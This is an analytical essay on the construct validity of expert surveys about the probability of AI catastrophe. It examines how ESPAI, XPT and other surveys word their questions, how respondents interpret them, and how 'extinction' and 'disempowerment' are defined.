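# Construct validity of expert surveys on the probability of AI catastrophe

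## What the surveys ask and what it means for an answer to be valid

Expert surveys on AI catastrophe ask people who build AI, study it or forecast its effects how likely AI is to wipe out humanity or permanently strip it of control over its future. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an often-quoted median answer of 5% from the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts runs. This means that at least half of the respondents answered 5% or less, and at least half answered 5% or more.

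The 5% figure refers to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" caused by future AI advances, with no date specified. It comes from 1,321 researchers, a random subset of the 2,778 who took part. All had published in 2022 at one of six leading AI venues, and the 2,778 were 15% of the researchers AI Impacts had reached by email. A headline that reads "AI experts see a 5% chance of human extinction" leaves out disempowerment and the 85% of researchers who did not reply.

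AI Impacts ran the ESPAI, a survey of researchers with recent papers at leading AI venues, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which AI experts and superforecasters (people chosen for their accurate forecasts in past tournaments) spent months trying to persuade one another. Since 2025 the institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys a standing group of experts over time. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study of 272 specialists in AI risk. In a Delphi study, experts give ratings, see how the group answered and rate again. Other researchers have reused the ESPAI question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted it for an audience at Harvard University, and *Large language models put existential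 risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put it word for word to AI systems.

### Probability as degree of belief

An insurer estimates a driver's risk of an accident from past accidents among similar drivers, a set of cases known as a reference class. Nobody calculated the 5% this way. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that AI catastrophe has no usable reference class. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. In their view, none of these bears on the central uncertainties, which are whether people will develop superintelligent AI and whether they will lose control of it. They contrast this with asteroid strikes, where scientists can extrapolate from thousands of observed small impacts to large ones that nobody has seen.

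A respondent gives a probability in another sense, a degree of belief, which is how confident that person is that the event will happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* sets out the classic way to make this exact, which the mathematician Bruno de Finetti framed in terms of bets. Your degree of belief in an event is *p* if *p* is the price at which you would equally well buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. If you buy the bet at price *c*, you gain 1 − *c* with probability *p* and lose *c* with probability 1 − *p*, so your expected gain is *p*(1 − *c*) − (1 − *p*)*c* = *p* − *c*. The bet is fair only when this is zero, so *c* must equal *p*. For example, someone who thinks five cents is the fair price of a ticket that pays a dollar if the event happens has a degree of belief of 5%.

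This procedure fails for extinction. If extinction happens, the winner is dead and the prize is worth nothing, but so is the money paid for the ticket. The expected value of buying the ticket is therefore −(1 − *p*)*c*, a loss at any price above zero. Someone who puts the probability of extinction at 5% and someone who puts it at 50% would both refuse to buy, so a survey designer couldn't tell them apart by their refusals. The usual fix is to define degree of belief by the price a person regards as fair, whether or not any bet takes place. This makes the definition work for extinction, but the survey designer has only the respondent's word for what that price is.

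It also allows for people who have no single price. Someone might be willing to buy the ticket at one cent and sell it at ten, but do neither at prices in between. Such a person has an imprecise degree of belief, and a survey that accepts only one number forces them to pick one that their belief does not determine.

The rules of probability don't narrow the range of acceptable answers much either. They require coherence, so a respondent can't rate extinction as more likely than "extinction or disempowerment", and orthodox subjectivists add a rule for revising beliefs on new evidence. A researcher who answers 0.1% and one who answers 60% can both satisfy these requirements.

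### Construct validity

People arguing about figures like the 5% often conflate three questions: whether the number reflects what the respondent believes, whether that belief is about the outcome named in the headline, and whether the belief is correct.

An answer may not express a belief, and a belief it does express may be misreported or wrong. A researcher who thinks extinction extremely unlikely, but types 5 because it is a small number that comes easily to mind, has not expressed a belief of 5%. Another may type 5 while thinking mostly of disempowerment, which is a real belief but would be misreported in a headline about extinction. A third may have a clear view about extinction, report it exactly, and be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

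Construct validity is the degree to which an answer reflects what the survey is meant to measure, which here is a belief about a specified outcome. Whether the belief is true is a separate question, and much of the public criticism is about that. When Narayanan and Kapoor call such estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers", they are objecting that the beliefs have no adequate basis. They could be right even if a survey measured the feelings well. Conversely, a badly worded question is not evidence that the risk is lower or higher than 5%.

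The term "construct validity" comes from psychological testing. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, defined a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Anxiety is one example, and a belief about AI would be another. Construct validity matters when testers have no universally accepted outside standard to compare a test with, and so have to build the case for its validity from many partial comparisons.

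Cronbach and Meehl use the thermometer as an illustration. People first judged heat by touch, and they had no obvious reason to think a column of mercury measured the same thing. They came to accept that it did because its readings broadly agreed with touch, different observers read it alike, and it made other regularities, such as melting points, come out more cleanly. Eventually physicists had a theory that explained why. The thermometer ended up as a better measure than the sense of touch against which people had first checked it. Measurement of beliefs about AI catastrophe is at a much earlier stage. In any case, Cronbach and Meehl asked for as definite a statement as possible of the degree of validity, rather than a verdict of "valid" or "invalid".

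Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, added that validity is a property of how people interpret and use a score, not of the test itself. The same 5% may therefore be fairly good evidence of how a sample of AI researchers answered a broad question about humanity's fate, but poor evidence of how likely "experts" think it is that everyone will die this century. Messick described two ways an interpretation can fail. The measure may be too narrow and miss part of the construct, as when someone uses a question about extinction alone to cover existential catastrophe in general. Or the answers may vary for reasons unrelated to the construct, such as a habit of choosing round numbers. Messick held that both problems occur to some extent in every assessment.

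### Evidence for and against validity

Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. AI Impacts had asked 149 researchers the same question in 2022, and their median was also 5%. That is reassuring about the group median, but it does not establish that any individual would give the same answer twice, since a median can stay the same while individual answers change. Two samples can also misread a question in the same way. Cronbach and Meehl pointed out that whether scores should be stable depends on the theory of what is being measured. Stability is not always a good sign here, because beliefs about AI should change when the evidence does.

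Convergent evidence for validity is agreement between two measures of the same construct. In the 2023 ESPAI, some researchers estimated when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimated the same for every *occupation*. The combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. Grace and colleagues could not say why. The wording around the two questions differed, and respondents to the occupations version had first considered particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon. Some may also have thought that version asked about adoption, although the instructions specified feasibility. Cronbach and Meehl noted that when measures fail to converge, the fault may lie in either measure or in the construct. Still, the gap of almost seventy years between near-equivalent questions is a reason for caution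 about any answer that researchers obtained with only one wording.

A measure should also be distinguishable from measures of other things, and discriminant evidence shows whether it is. AI Impacts asked how much concern eleven AI scenarios deserved. A high rating could mean that a respondent thought the scenario was likely, disastrous, or both, and Grace and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell which from the results. Asking about the probability of catastrophe is meant to avoid this ambiguity, but whether it does needs to be tested, because respondents who dread an outcome may well give it a higher probability.

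Criterion evidence comes from comparing answers with observable events. The ESPAI supplies some, because respondents also forecast when AI would manage 39 specific tasks, from folding laundry to solving a famous open problem in mathematics, and these forecasts can be checked over time. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that skill at one kind of question transfers to one as different as catastrophe. They add that a forecaster who inflates every very small probability to 1% loses almost nothing in accuracy scores on ordinary questions, so even a long and excellent record would hardly reveal the habit. Evidence that a group forecasts AI progress badly would therefore be a reason for caution, but evidence that it forecasts well cannot confirm its 5% estimate for catastrophe.

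### How a respondent arrives at a number

Another source of evidence, which Messick thought possibly the most illuminating, is the process by which people produce their answers. *Cognitive Sciences and Survey Methods* (Tourangeau, 1984) gives survey psychologists' standard account, which divides answering into four steps: understanding the question, recalling what is relevant, making a judgment, and selecting a response. Errors can occur at each step, even when the question is simply whether you have seen a doctor in the past two weeks. You may mistake which two weeks the interviewer means, forget a visit, misdate one you remember, or leave it out because it embarrasses you.

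Vague words make survey questions harder to understand. In *Everyday Concepts and Classification Errors*, Tourangeau, Conrad and colleagues examined questions about disability and residence. They found that respondents can miss that a survey is using an everyday word in a technical sense, and can struggle to apply the word to borderline cases. "Disempowerment" is prone to both problems. For example, researchers may disagree about whether it includes a comfortable world in which machines make every important decision.

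People faced with an unfamiliar term also look for its meaning in the surrounding questions. *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement* (Tourangeau and Rasinski, 1988) describes an experiment on the Monetary Control Bill, an obscure measure before the US Congress. Among respondents who had first answered a block of questions about inflation, 27.5% favored the bill, compared with 12.5% of those who had first answered neutral questions. The first group apparently took it for an anti-inflation measure.

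Recall works differently for catastrophe than for visits to the doctor, since there is no past event to remember. Respondents draw instead on arguments, scenarios, news stories and perhaps other people's estimates. Tourangeau and Rasinski compare retrieval to drawing a sample that overrepresents whatever is easiest to recall. A question that names a particular cause, such as loss of control over AI systems, makes that cause easier to recall. A respondent's answers can also change while their outlook stays the same, because they may think of different considerations next month. This effect is stronger for people with no settled opinion, and Tourangeau expected their answers to be quite unreliable.

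The respondent then has to turn this material into a judgment, and the size of the task affects how well they can do it. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) describes three successive designs for an expert survey on that risk. The first asked for an estimate of every variable in the paper's model, which experts found cumbersome and hard to reason about. The second asked for one judgment of the whole scenario, with a list of factors to bear in mind. This overloaded experts in a different way and hid which factors had driven their answers. Only the third, which fell between the other two, drew no complaints about the level of detail. The ESPAI question resembles the second design, without the list. Numbers in a question can also influence the judgment, because people tend to start from a figure at hand and adjust too little.

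Finally, the respondent has to fit the judgment to the answer format. Someone who thinks "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out" could answer 1%, 5% or 10%. The ESPAI let people type any number. At the Harvard event, respondents chose among ranges, and the analysis treated every answer in the 40% to 60% range as 50%. People may also edit an answer before they give it, to stay consistent with their earlier answers or to avoid looking foolish.

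The four steps describe a respondent who is trying to answer carefully. In a later review, *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint*, Tourangeau (2018) judged that the model still generates useful research but neglects motivation and social pressure. He recommended supplementing it with work on satisficing, which means settling for an answer that is good enough. A busy researcher who meets the extinction question late in a questionnaire can skip most of the recall and judgment and type a small round number such as 5. The data file records that answer the same way as a 5 from a colleague who thought about the question for an hour.

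## Deciding whether to ask for a probability

Survey designers can study what AI researchers think about catastrophe without asking for a probability. They can instead ask how worried researchers are, which risks deserve the most attention, or what researchers want governments and companies to do. These questions measure different constructs, so one person's answers can seem inconsistent without contradicting each other.

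The 2023 ESPAI contained all four kinds. Besides obtaining the 5% median, Grace and colleagues asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. The spread of false information ranked first, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern, and a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with the wrong goals ranked seventh. The survey also summarized the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that advanced AI will give people exactly what they ask for rather than what they want, and 54% called this problem very important or among the most important in the field. But respondents generally didn't think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. 35% said slower AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 39% said faster progress would.

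Many of these questions went to different random subsets of the sample, so the comparison is between groups. Such a pattern can arise without anyone being confused, because worry depends on severity as well as likelihood, priorities depend on whether more effort would help, and policy views depend on a measure's downsides. A researcher who puts the probability of extinction at 5% may want faster progress because they expect AI to cure diseases, or because they fear that a less careful country will develop advanced AI first.

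The 272 specialists in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* rated the severity of AI risks and picked their top three concerns. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth as a concern and twentieth by severity. The survey's design may explain part of the gap, since experts rated severity only for risks in their own field but chose their concerns from the whole list.

Asking researchers about policy can be worthwhile even if they are poor forecasters. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 machine-learning researchers because such researchers influence AI governance through their work, advocacy and choice of employers.

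### What worries AI researchers most

A team at University College London (UCL) designed its survey around attitudes and avoided forecasts (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*). In summer 2024, the team emailed 99,516 randomly selected people who had recently published AI papers. 7,595 started the questionnaire, which the team reports as a response rate of 7.6%, and 5,318 finished it. The team analyzed only the 4,260 completed questionnaires from people who had ticked "yes" on a consent form, which excluded a fifth of those completed.

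In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the ESPAI, contrasts the 4% response rate she gives for the UCL survey with 15% for her own 2023 survey. The 4% includes only questionnaires the UCL team analyzed, whereas the 15% includes everyone who entered any answer. The completion rates are closer, at about 5% for the UCL survey and 14% for Grace's.

The UCL team asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and 3,718 people wrote an answer. The researchers sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories, with up to three per answer. Malicious use was the most common at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). About 126 people (3.4%) mentioned existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues call these results a "corrective" to the focus on long-term, speculative risks in AI safety.

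The exact figure depends on how the coders defined their categories. They counted "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately, whereas the ESPAI question combines extinction and disempowerment. All three categories together come to at most 8.4%, and some of those answers were not about catastrophe. On the other hand, Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, notes that few people who worried about misuse said which uses they had in mind, so the coders could have put someone afraid of an engineered pandemic under "malicious use".

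However one counts, only a small minority named existential risk as their main worry. This doesn't contradict a 5% median. A researcher who thinks AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction, and is certain that fabricated videos are already distorting elections, may well name the videos when asked for one worry. If all 3,718 people reasoned this way, nobody would name existential risk and the median probability would still be 5%. The UCL result doesn't confirm the median either, because it could equally come from a field in which almost everyone puts the chance at one in a million and a few people are alarmed.

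The results look fairly similar where the two surveys overlap. Misinformation ranked third in one and first in the other, and AI catastrophe was not near the top of either. This suggests that much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in the questions rather than the respondents.

Answers to open questions about the biggest problem also depend on the time frame people have in mind. In *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011) randomly assigned 906 American adults to one of four wordings of such a question. Of those asked for the most important problem facing the country today, 49% named the economy or unemployment and 1% named global warming or the environment. Of those asked for the most serious problem the world will face in the future "if nothing is done to stop it", 10% named the economy or unemployment and 25% named global warming or the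 environment. A telephone survey using these two wordings gave much the same result. The second wording lets people name a problem even if they expect society to solve it. The UCL question did not specify a period, so respondents who were thinking of this year's products, or who expected engineers to solve alignment in time, could take extinction seriously and still not mention it.

### Beliefs that form during the survey

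Asking for a probability assumes that the respondent has a belief to report. In the 1960s the political scientist Philip Converse studied Americans who had answered the same policy questions in three interviews over four years. On some issues many people's answers seemed to change almost at random, and he concluded that these people had no real opinion. He called their answers "non-attitudes". Later researchers put more weight on the possibility that people construct a judgment on the spot from whatever comes to mind, as respondents apparently did with the Monetary Control Bill. Such a judgment may be sensible, but the respondent did not hold it before the survey.

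This seems to be common in the ESPAI. Grace and her colleagues asked respondents how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. They explained the second-highest answer, "a lot", as "I have thought enough to have my own views on the topic", so people who chose a lower answer were not claiming to have their own views. Only 10.3% chose the highest answer, "a great deal".

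Among people who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little", the median probability of extinction or disempowerment was still 5%. AI Impacts uses this to argue that researchers with a strong interest in AI safety did not produce the headline figure, and it is good evidence for that. It is weaker evidence against non-attitudes. These respondents may have reasoned quickly to much the same view as their better-informed colleagues, or 5% may be what a cautious person types when asked about any unlikely disaster. Researchers could test this by asking the same people about a disaster whose frequency scientists can estimate, such as a large asteroid strike in the next century, since someone who answers 5% to that too probably means "unlikely".

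On average, 96% of those who saw an ordinary ESPAI question answered it, which is evidence against the suspicion that unconcerned researchers dropped out. But it isn't evidence that respondents already had a view, since people will also give opinions on a bill they have never heard of.

O'Donovan and colleagues make the related complaint that surveys of predictions "mask the uncertainty and diversity" normal in science. The complaint about diversity is weak, because Grace and colleagues published the spread of answers. These ran from extreme optimism to extreme pessimism, and 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. The complaint about uncertainty is stronger, because the data don't distinguish a firm 5% from a 5% given by someone who would have been just as happy with 0.5% or 20%. The UCL question has a similar limitation, because respondents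 asked for "one thing" can't show how close their second worry came to the first.

### Whether informed guesses are worth collecting

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take the 2023 ESPAI after reading the questions. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that he doubted most respondents were "performing a careful risk analysis". He is almost certainly right about the effort involved, as the whole questionnaire takes about 15 minutes. He wanted funders to pay for research that assesses each risk and benefit. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who regretted taking part, objected that the survey invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

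Careful analysis might not help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that forecasters have neither a reference class nor a theory from which to deduce a probability. By contrast, they describe a story in which Sherlock Holmes can put the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds because he has worked out that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel. Some forecasters have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but these estimates are not evidence of whether people would lose control of such a system. Narayanan and Kapoor also read the reasons that XPT participants gave for their forecasts and found mostly the kind of speculation that anyone might offer.

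They object to the use of these numbers in public policy. They argue that a government owes people an explanation when it restricts what they may do, and that a forecaster's number does not provide one. They do not object to such forecasts as research or as an aid to private decisions. But a survey designer can't count on the results being used only for those purposes, because *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024) points out that US government documents on AI frequently cite surveys.

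The first of Grace's two replies is that people have often assumed that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk. If that were true, it would be a strong reason for the public to feel reassured, but the survey answers show that it is false. This reply works even if researchers forecast badly, because the assumption is about what researchers think. However, it doesn't need a probability. For each of the eleven scenarios, including catastrophe from an AI system with the wrong goals, more than 30% of ESPAI respondents said that it deserved substantial or extreme concern, which refutes the assumption more directly than a median of 5% does.

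Her second reply is that policy already rests on guesses. A government that decides whether to rush a technology or regulate it is implicitly guessing how large the benefits and harms will be. Grace argues that without a trustworthy model, the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unacknowledged guesses of whoever makes the decision. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks officials can avoid guessing by ignoring surveys. It does less to justify any particular number, since averaging many guesses cancels individual errors but not shared ones. Officials can also look for measures that would be worthwhile whether the probability of catastrophe is 0.1% or 10%. Grace recommends treating the answers as rough estimates, and says that more dedicated analysis is often a better response than acting on the exact figures.

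### Ranges, words and "no view"

If a single number suggests more precision than respondents have, the designer can let them give a range. Someone who would buy the one-dollar betting ticket at one cent and sell it at ten cents, but do neither at prices in between, could then answer "1% to 10%". Asking for the lowest and highest probabilities the respondent considers reasonable is more practical in a questionnaire than using bets, although people will differ in how strictly they read "reasonable".

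Ranges are harder to use in decisions than single probabilities. Suppose a safety measure costs 3 units and would reliably prevent a catastrophe that would cost 100. The measure is worth buying if the catastrophe's probability is above 3%. An answer of 5% favors buying it, but an answer of "1% to 10%" doesn't settle the decision. Someone with no idea of the probability can honestly answer "0% to 100%", which doesn't help with the decision at all.

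Asking for a single number leaves this problem in place, because a respondent who has a range in mind must then choose a point within it. Narayanan and Kapoor note that some scoring rules penalize forecasters far more for underestimating the probability of a rare event than for overestimating it, so a forecaster who expects to be scored this way has reason to report the top of the range. Nobody scores ESPAI respondents on the extinction question, so they may pick the top, the middle or whatever number they think will seem respectable.

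For each risk they rated, the Delphi specialists divided 100% among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Unlike a single severity rating, this distinguishes someone who expects moderate harm from someone who thinks the harm will probably be either negligible or catastrophic. But it takes more work, and each share is still a single number, so respondents can't show how unsure they are about the probability of catastrophe.

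Verbal scales are easier to answer and don't suggest false precision, but "unlikely" means different things to different people. Grace and colleagues therefore attached numbers to the words on some questions, as in "very unlikely (<10%)". That category would be too broad for a question about extinction. The median answer was 5%, so at least half of the answers would fall into it, and a reader couldn't tell an answer of 5% from an answer of one in a million.

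A "no view" option addresses non-attitudes, but it also lets busy respondents skip a question they could have answered. It can bias the result if careful people choose it more often than confident people do. Noncommittal answers can also be hard to interpret. In the UCL survey, 25% neither agreed nor disagreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable. They may have been undecided or found the term too vague, since the team deliberately left it undefined.

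A better design is to ask respondents first whether they had a view before the survey, and then to ask everyone for a best guess and a range. The analyst can then report respondents with and without a prior view separately, without excluding anyone. ESPAI already includes a question about prior thought, which partly serves this purpose.

### A rule for choosing

Before writing the question, the designer should write down the sentence that the result is meant to support, then ask about the quantity in that sentence. If the sentence is "Researchers worry more about misinformation than about extinction," the designer should ask how worried respondents are about each. If it is "Researchers want slower development," the designer should ask a policy question that states what slowing down would involve. The designer should ask for a probability when the sentence contains one or when someone has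 to weigh the risk against a cost, and should then also ask for a range and whether the respondent had a view before the survey. If no decision or claim depends on whether the answer is 1% or 10%, a question about concern is enough and involves less false precision.

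## Defining the outcome: extinction, disempowerment or "extremely bad"

Survey designers have to define the outcome whose probability they ask for. AI surveys have asked about human extinction, deaths above some threshold, humanity's loss of control over its future, and the loss of most of the future's potential value. Respondents can give these outcomes very different probabilities without contradicting themselves, so it makes little sense to compare figures from two surveys without first checking the definitions.

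### Three versions of the ESPAI question

In 2016 the AI Impacts survey's only measure of catastrophe was the category "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", one of five in a question about AI's long-run effects. The median probability respondents gave it was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, explained that the level of badness in this question had come to seem ambiguous, so she added two questions in 2022 that named extinction. AI Impacts added a third in 2023. Each respondent got one of the added questions at random.

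| Outcome | 2022 median | 2023 median | 2023 mean | Answered 10% or more in 2023 | Respondents in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 5% | 16.2% | 47% | 1,321 |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems causes the same | 10% | 10% | 19.4% | 51% | 661 |
| Future AI advances cause the same within the next 100 years | not asked | 5% | 14.4% | 41% | 655 |

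The means come from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The shares come from Grace and colleagues, who describe them as answers of "at least" 10% in one place and "greater than" 10% in another. "At least" must be right, because no more than half of the answers can lie above a median of 10%.

The second row looks impossible. Losing control of AI systems is only one of the ways in which AI advances could cause extinction or disempowerment. Someone might use AI to design a plague, for example, or two countries might destroy each other with AI weapons that work exactly as intended. The probability of the whole is the probability of the part plus the probability of everything else:

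P(catastrophe from AI) = P(catastrophe from loss of control) + P(catastrophe from AI in other ways)

The last term can't be negative, so nobody can coherently give the narrower question a higher probability than the broader one. If everyone in a group answers coherently, the group's median for the narrower question can't be higher either. Yet in both years, the median answer to the narrower question was twice the median answer to the broader one.

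This doesn't show that any respondent was incoherent, because each question went to a different random group. One group may happen to be a little more worried than the other. Grace suggested this explanation in 2022, and added that the median was close to the divide between 5% and 10%.

The divide matters because people like round numbers. If hardly anyone answers 6%, 7%, 8% or 9%, the median will nearly always be either 5% or 10%. Suppose 53 of 100 people answer 5% or less and the other 47 answer 10% or more. Their median is 5%. If 49 people in a second group of 100 answer 5% or less and 51 answer 10% or more, the median is 10%, twice as high, although the groups differ by only four people. These are the shares in the 2023 data. With groups as large as those in the survey, chance alone would produce a gap of at least four percentage points, in either direction, about one time in ten.

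Rounding therefore explains why a small difference looks like a doubling, but there may still have been a real difference. The narrower question also had the higher median in 2022. In 2023 its mean was 3.2 points higher, and a mean, unlike a median, doesn't jump from 5 to 10 when a few people change their answers. Mentioning loss of control may have brought that danger to mind. Some respondents may also have taken the question to mean "If humans can't control advanced AI, how likely is extinction?", which would justify a higher answer. Researchers could distinguish these explanations from chance by giving both questions to the same people and asking those who gave the narrower one a higher probability how they had interpreted it and what they had in mind.

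In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace uses the part-whole rule to defend the headline figure. She argues that if some respondents put the risk within 100 years at 5% or more, and others say the same of a more specific version of the problem, then the whole group must put the total risk at 5% or more. This is sound if respondents are coherent. But the same reasoning applied to the control question implies a median of at least 10% for the total risk, and when AI Impacts asked about the total risk directly, the median was 5%. The data support a median of about 5% to 10%, depending on the wording, and anyone who quotes only the 10% should mention that the broader question got a lower answer.

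### One number for two outcomes

All three questions join extinction and disempowerment with an "or". Let E be extinction and D be disempowerment in which people survive. The two can't both be humanity's final state, so

P(E or D) = P(E) + P(D)

If a respondent answers 5% to the combined question, their probability of extinction can be anything from 0% to 5%. One researcher may give this answer because they think that an AI system hostile enough to take over would kill everyone, and that no other outcome is worth worrying about. Another may give it because they think that extinction is practically impossible but that people have a 5% chance of becoming permanently dependent on machines. Nobody's probability of extinction can exceed their answer to the combined question, so if the group's median answer is 5%, its median for extinction alone is also between 0% and 5%.

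A headline that calls the 5% a chance of extinction therefore reports the top of the possible range as the estimate. Any calculation that uses the headline figure repeats the error. With eight billion people alive, a 5% chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths, but the expected number would be zero if the whole 5% were disempowerment that killed no one.

Grace writes in the FAQ that she made the question broader than extinction to also cover futures that some people survive but that are just as final for humanity. She acknowledges that this makes it unclear how much of the probability is for literal extinction, and says there is some evidence that the share is low. Some respondents commented on risks other than extinction, and in her experience AI researchers commonly express more concern about other issues. She adds that the shorthand "risk of extinction" can mislead, partly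 because "extinction" may bring to mind different causes than "disempowerment" does.

Her evidence is suggestive at best. People who write comments may not be typical, and a comment about another risk doesn't show how the writer divided their 5%. If anything, another part of the 2023 survey suggests the opposite. Among eleven scenarios rated for concern, a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with the wrong goals ranked seventh, while AI systems with the wrong goals becoming very powerful and reducing the role of humans in decisions ranked tenth. But these ratings measure concern, not probability. How respondents divided their probability remains unknown because nobody asked them, though a single follow-up question would have been enough.

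### What respondents take disempowerment to mean

Extinction has some borderline cases, but most people would agree on whether it had happened. Disempowerment is much less clear, and because the ESPAI question includes the word "similarly", respondents also have to decide which kinds of disempowerment are as permanent and severe as extinction. Someone who thinks a future with living, contented people could never be that bad will count almost nothing except extinction.

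Specialists also disagree about what counts as disempowerment. In February 2026, the organizers of a meeting for people who work on existential risk asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The median among the 59 who let their answers be published was 25%, but their comments show that they interpreted the question differently. One did not count a future as disempowerment as long as human preferences, after reflection, still had a major influence on it, even if people as they exist today were gone. Another excluded futures in which humanity deliberately hands over to a successor species that shares many of its values. A third put extinction below 10% and considered permanent disempowerment a significant possibility, but said it might not be bad. A fourth wondered how much control most people have over their time even now.

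An informal online poll tested more directly what people mean by "doom". Its author listed scenarios in order of severity, from mass suffering to a future in which everyone gains but inequality grows, and asked readers for the mildest one they would still call "doom". Only 21 people answered, far too few to generalize from, but about 80% of them didn't count disempowerment as doom. Those respondents would take "the probability of doom" and "the probability of extinction or disempowerment" to mean different things.

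The hardest case to classify is one in which AI systems run the economy, the courts and the armies, and everyone is healthy and rich, but nobody could take power back. Someone who cares mostly about welfare may regard this as a triumph, while someone who thinks humanity should decide its own future may regard it as an unrecoverable catastrophe. The wording of the ESPAI question is consistent with both views.

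In a 2025 paper on "gradual disempowerment", Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued that states and economies serve people partly because they depend on human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to serve people, who could gradually lose influence without any AI system attacking anyone or intending to take control. If so, disempowerment may not happen on any particular day. Survey respondents who picture a robot uprising will leave this path out of their estimates, while those who have read about gradual disempowerment may consider it the most likely one.

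It can also be unclear whose loss of power counts. A dictator who uses obedient AI systems to rule the world forever would disempower almost everyone, but arguably not "the human species", since a human would be in charge. Some respondents will count this because billions of people have lost control of their lives, while others will exclude it because AI has not taken control.

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, kept the loss of control separate from whether it would be bad. They asked 22 people who were either skeptical or concerned about AI risk when AI would displace humans as "the primary force that determines what happens in the future". They defined this as AI dominating people at least as thoroughly as people dominated other species in 2023. The median answers were 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 in the skeptical group. Rosenberg and colleagues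 noted that not all participants would necessarily see this displacement as bad. Leaving the value judgment out of the question can reveal whether people disagree about what will happen or about how to judge it.

### Counting deaths

The Forecasting Research Institute avoided these problems in the XPT by defining outcomes by how many people die or survive. According to a joint post by Rose Hadshar and the institute on the tournament's AI forecasts, extinction meant that AI would drive humanity extinct or reduce the world population below 5,000. Catastrophe meant that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period.

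Any extinction by 2100 would also count as a catastrophe, because the population can't fall from eight billion to 5,000 by then unless far more than a tenth of humanity dies in at least one five-year period. The probability of catastrophe should therefore be at least as high as the probability of extinction. AI experts' medians for 2100 were 3% for extinction and 12% for catastrophe, and superforecasters' were 0.38% and 2.13%, so both groups' medians meet this condition.

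These estimates also depend heavily on how the outcome is defined. Changing it from extinction to catastrophe multiplied the experts' median by four and the superforecasters' by nearly six. The experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters' for extinction and nearly six times for catastrophe. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) emphasizes this disagreement between the two groups, and reports that specialists were more pessimistic, especially about long-run threats from AI. But a reader who compares an estimate of extinction from one source with an estimate of catastrophe from another can find a gap almost as large even when people with the same views gave both estimates.

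Thresholds for "catastrophe" also vary widely outside the tournament. "Global catastrophe" has no standard meaning, and the examples in *Extinction of the human species* range from a disaster that kills 10 million people or costs $10 trillion to one that kills 10% of the world's population. The second threshold is about 80 times the first in deaths.

The XPT's extinction threshold made the answers clearer but narrower. Hadshar and the institute report that some forecasters gave low probabilities because killing nearly everyone would be a huge logistical challenge. Millions of people live in very remote places, and an AI system would have little reason to make the effort to find them. This is a good argument against extinction, but it has no bearing on whether the survivors, or a population of billions, would still control anything. The XPT figures therefore can't be used to check the ESPAI's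 5%, and a low XPT figure isn't evidence that forecasters think disempowerment is unlikely.

Even small changes to a definition can make comparisons harder. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked some of the same people about "human extinction" without the threshold of 5,000 survivors. Hadshar and the institute note this difference. It probably had little effect, since people who expect extinction are unlikely to be thinking of a few thousand survivors, but the institute would have to test that to be sure.

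Rosenberg and colleagues used a wider definition of existential catastrophe, which included both human extinction and "unrecoverable collapse". They defined collapse as a world economy of less than $1 trillion a year (about 1% of world output in 2022), or a population below one million, for at least a million years, beginning before 2100. By the end of the project, the concerned group's median probability of such a catastrophe caused by AI was 20% and the skeptics' was 0.12%. For the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were 32% and 1%. Many scenarios that the skeptics thought possible evidently involved enormous numbers of deaths followed by some recovery.

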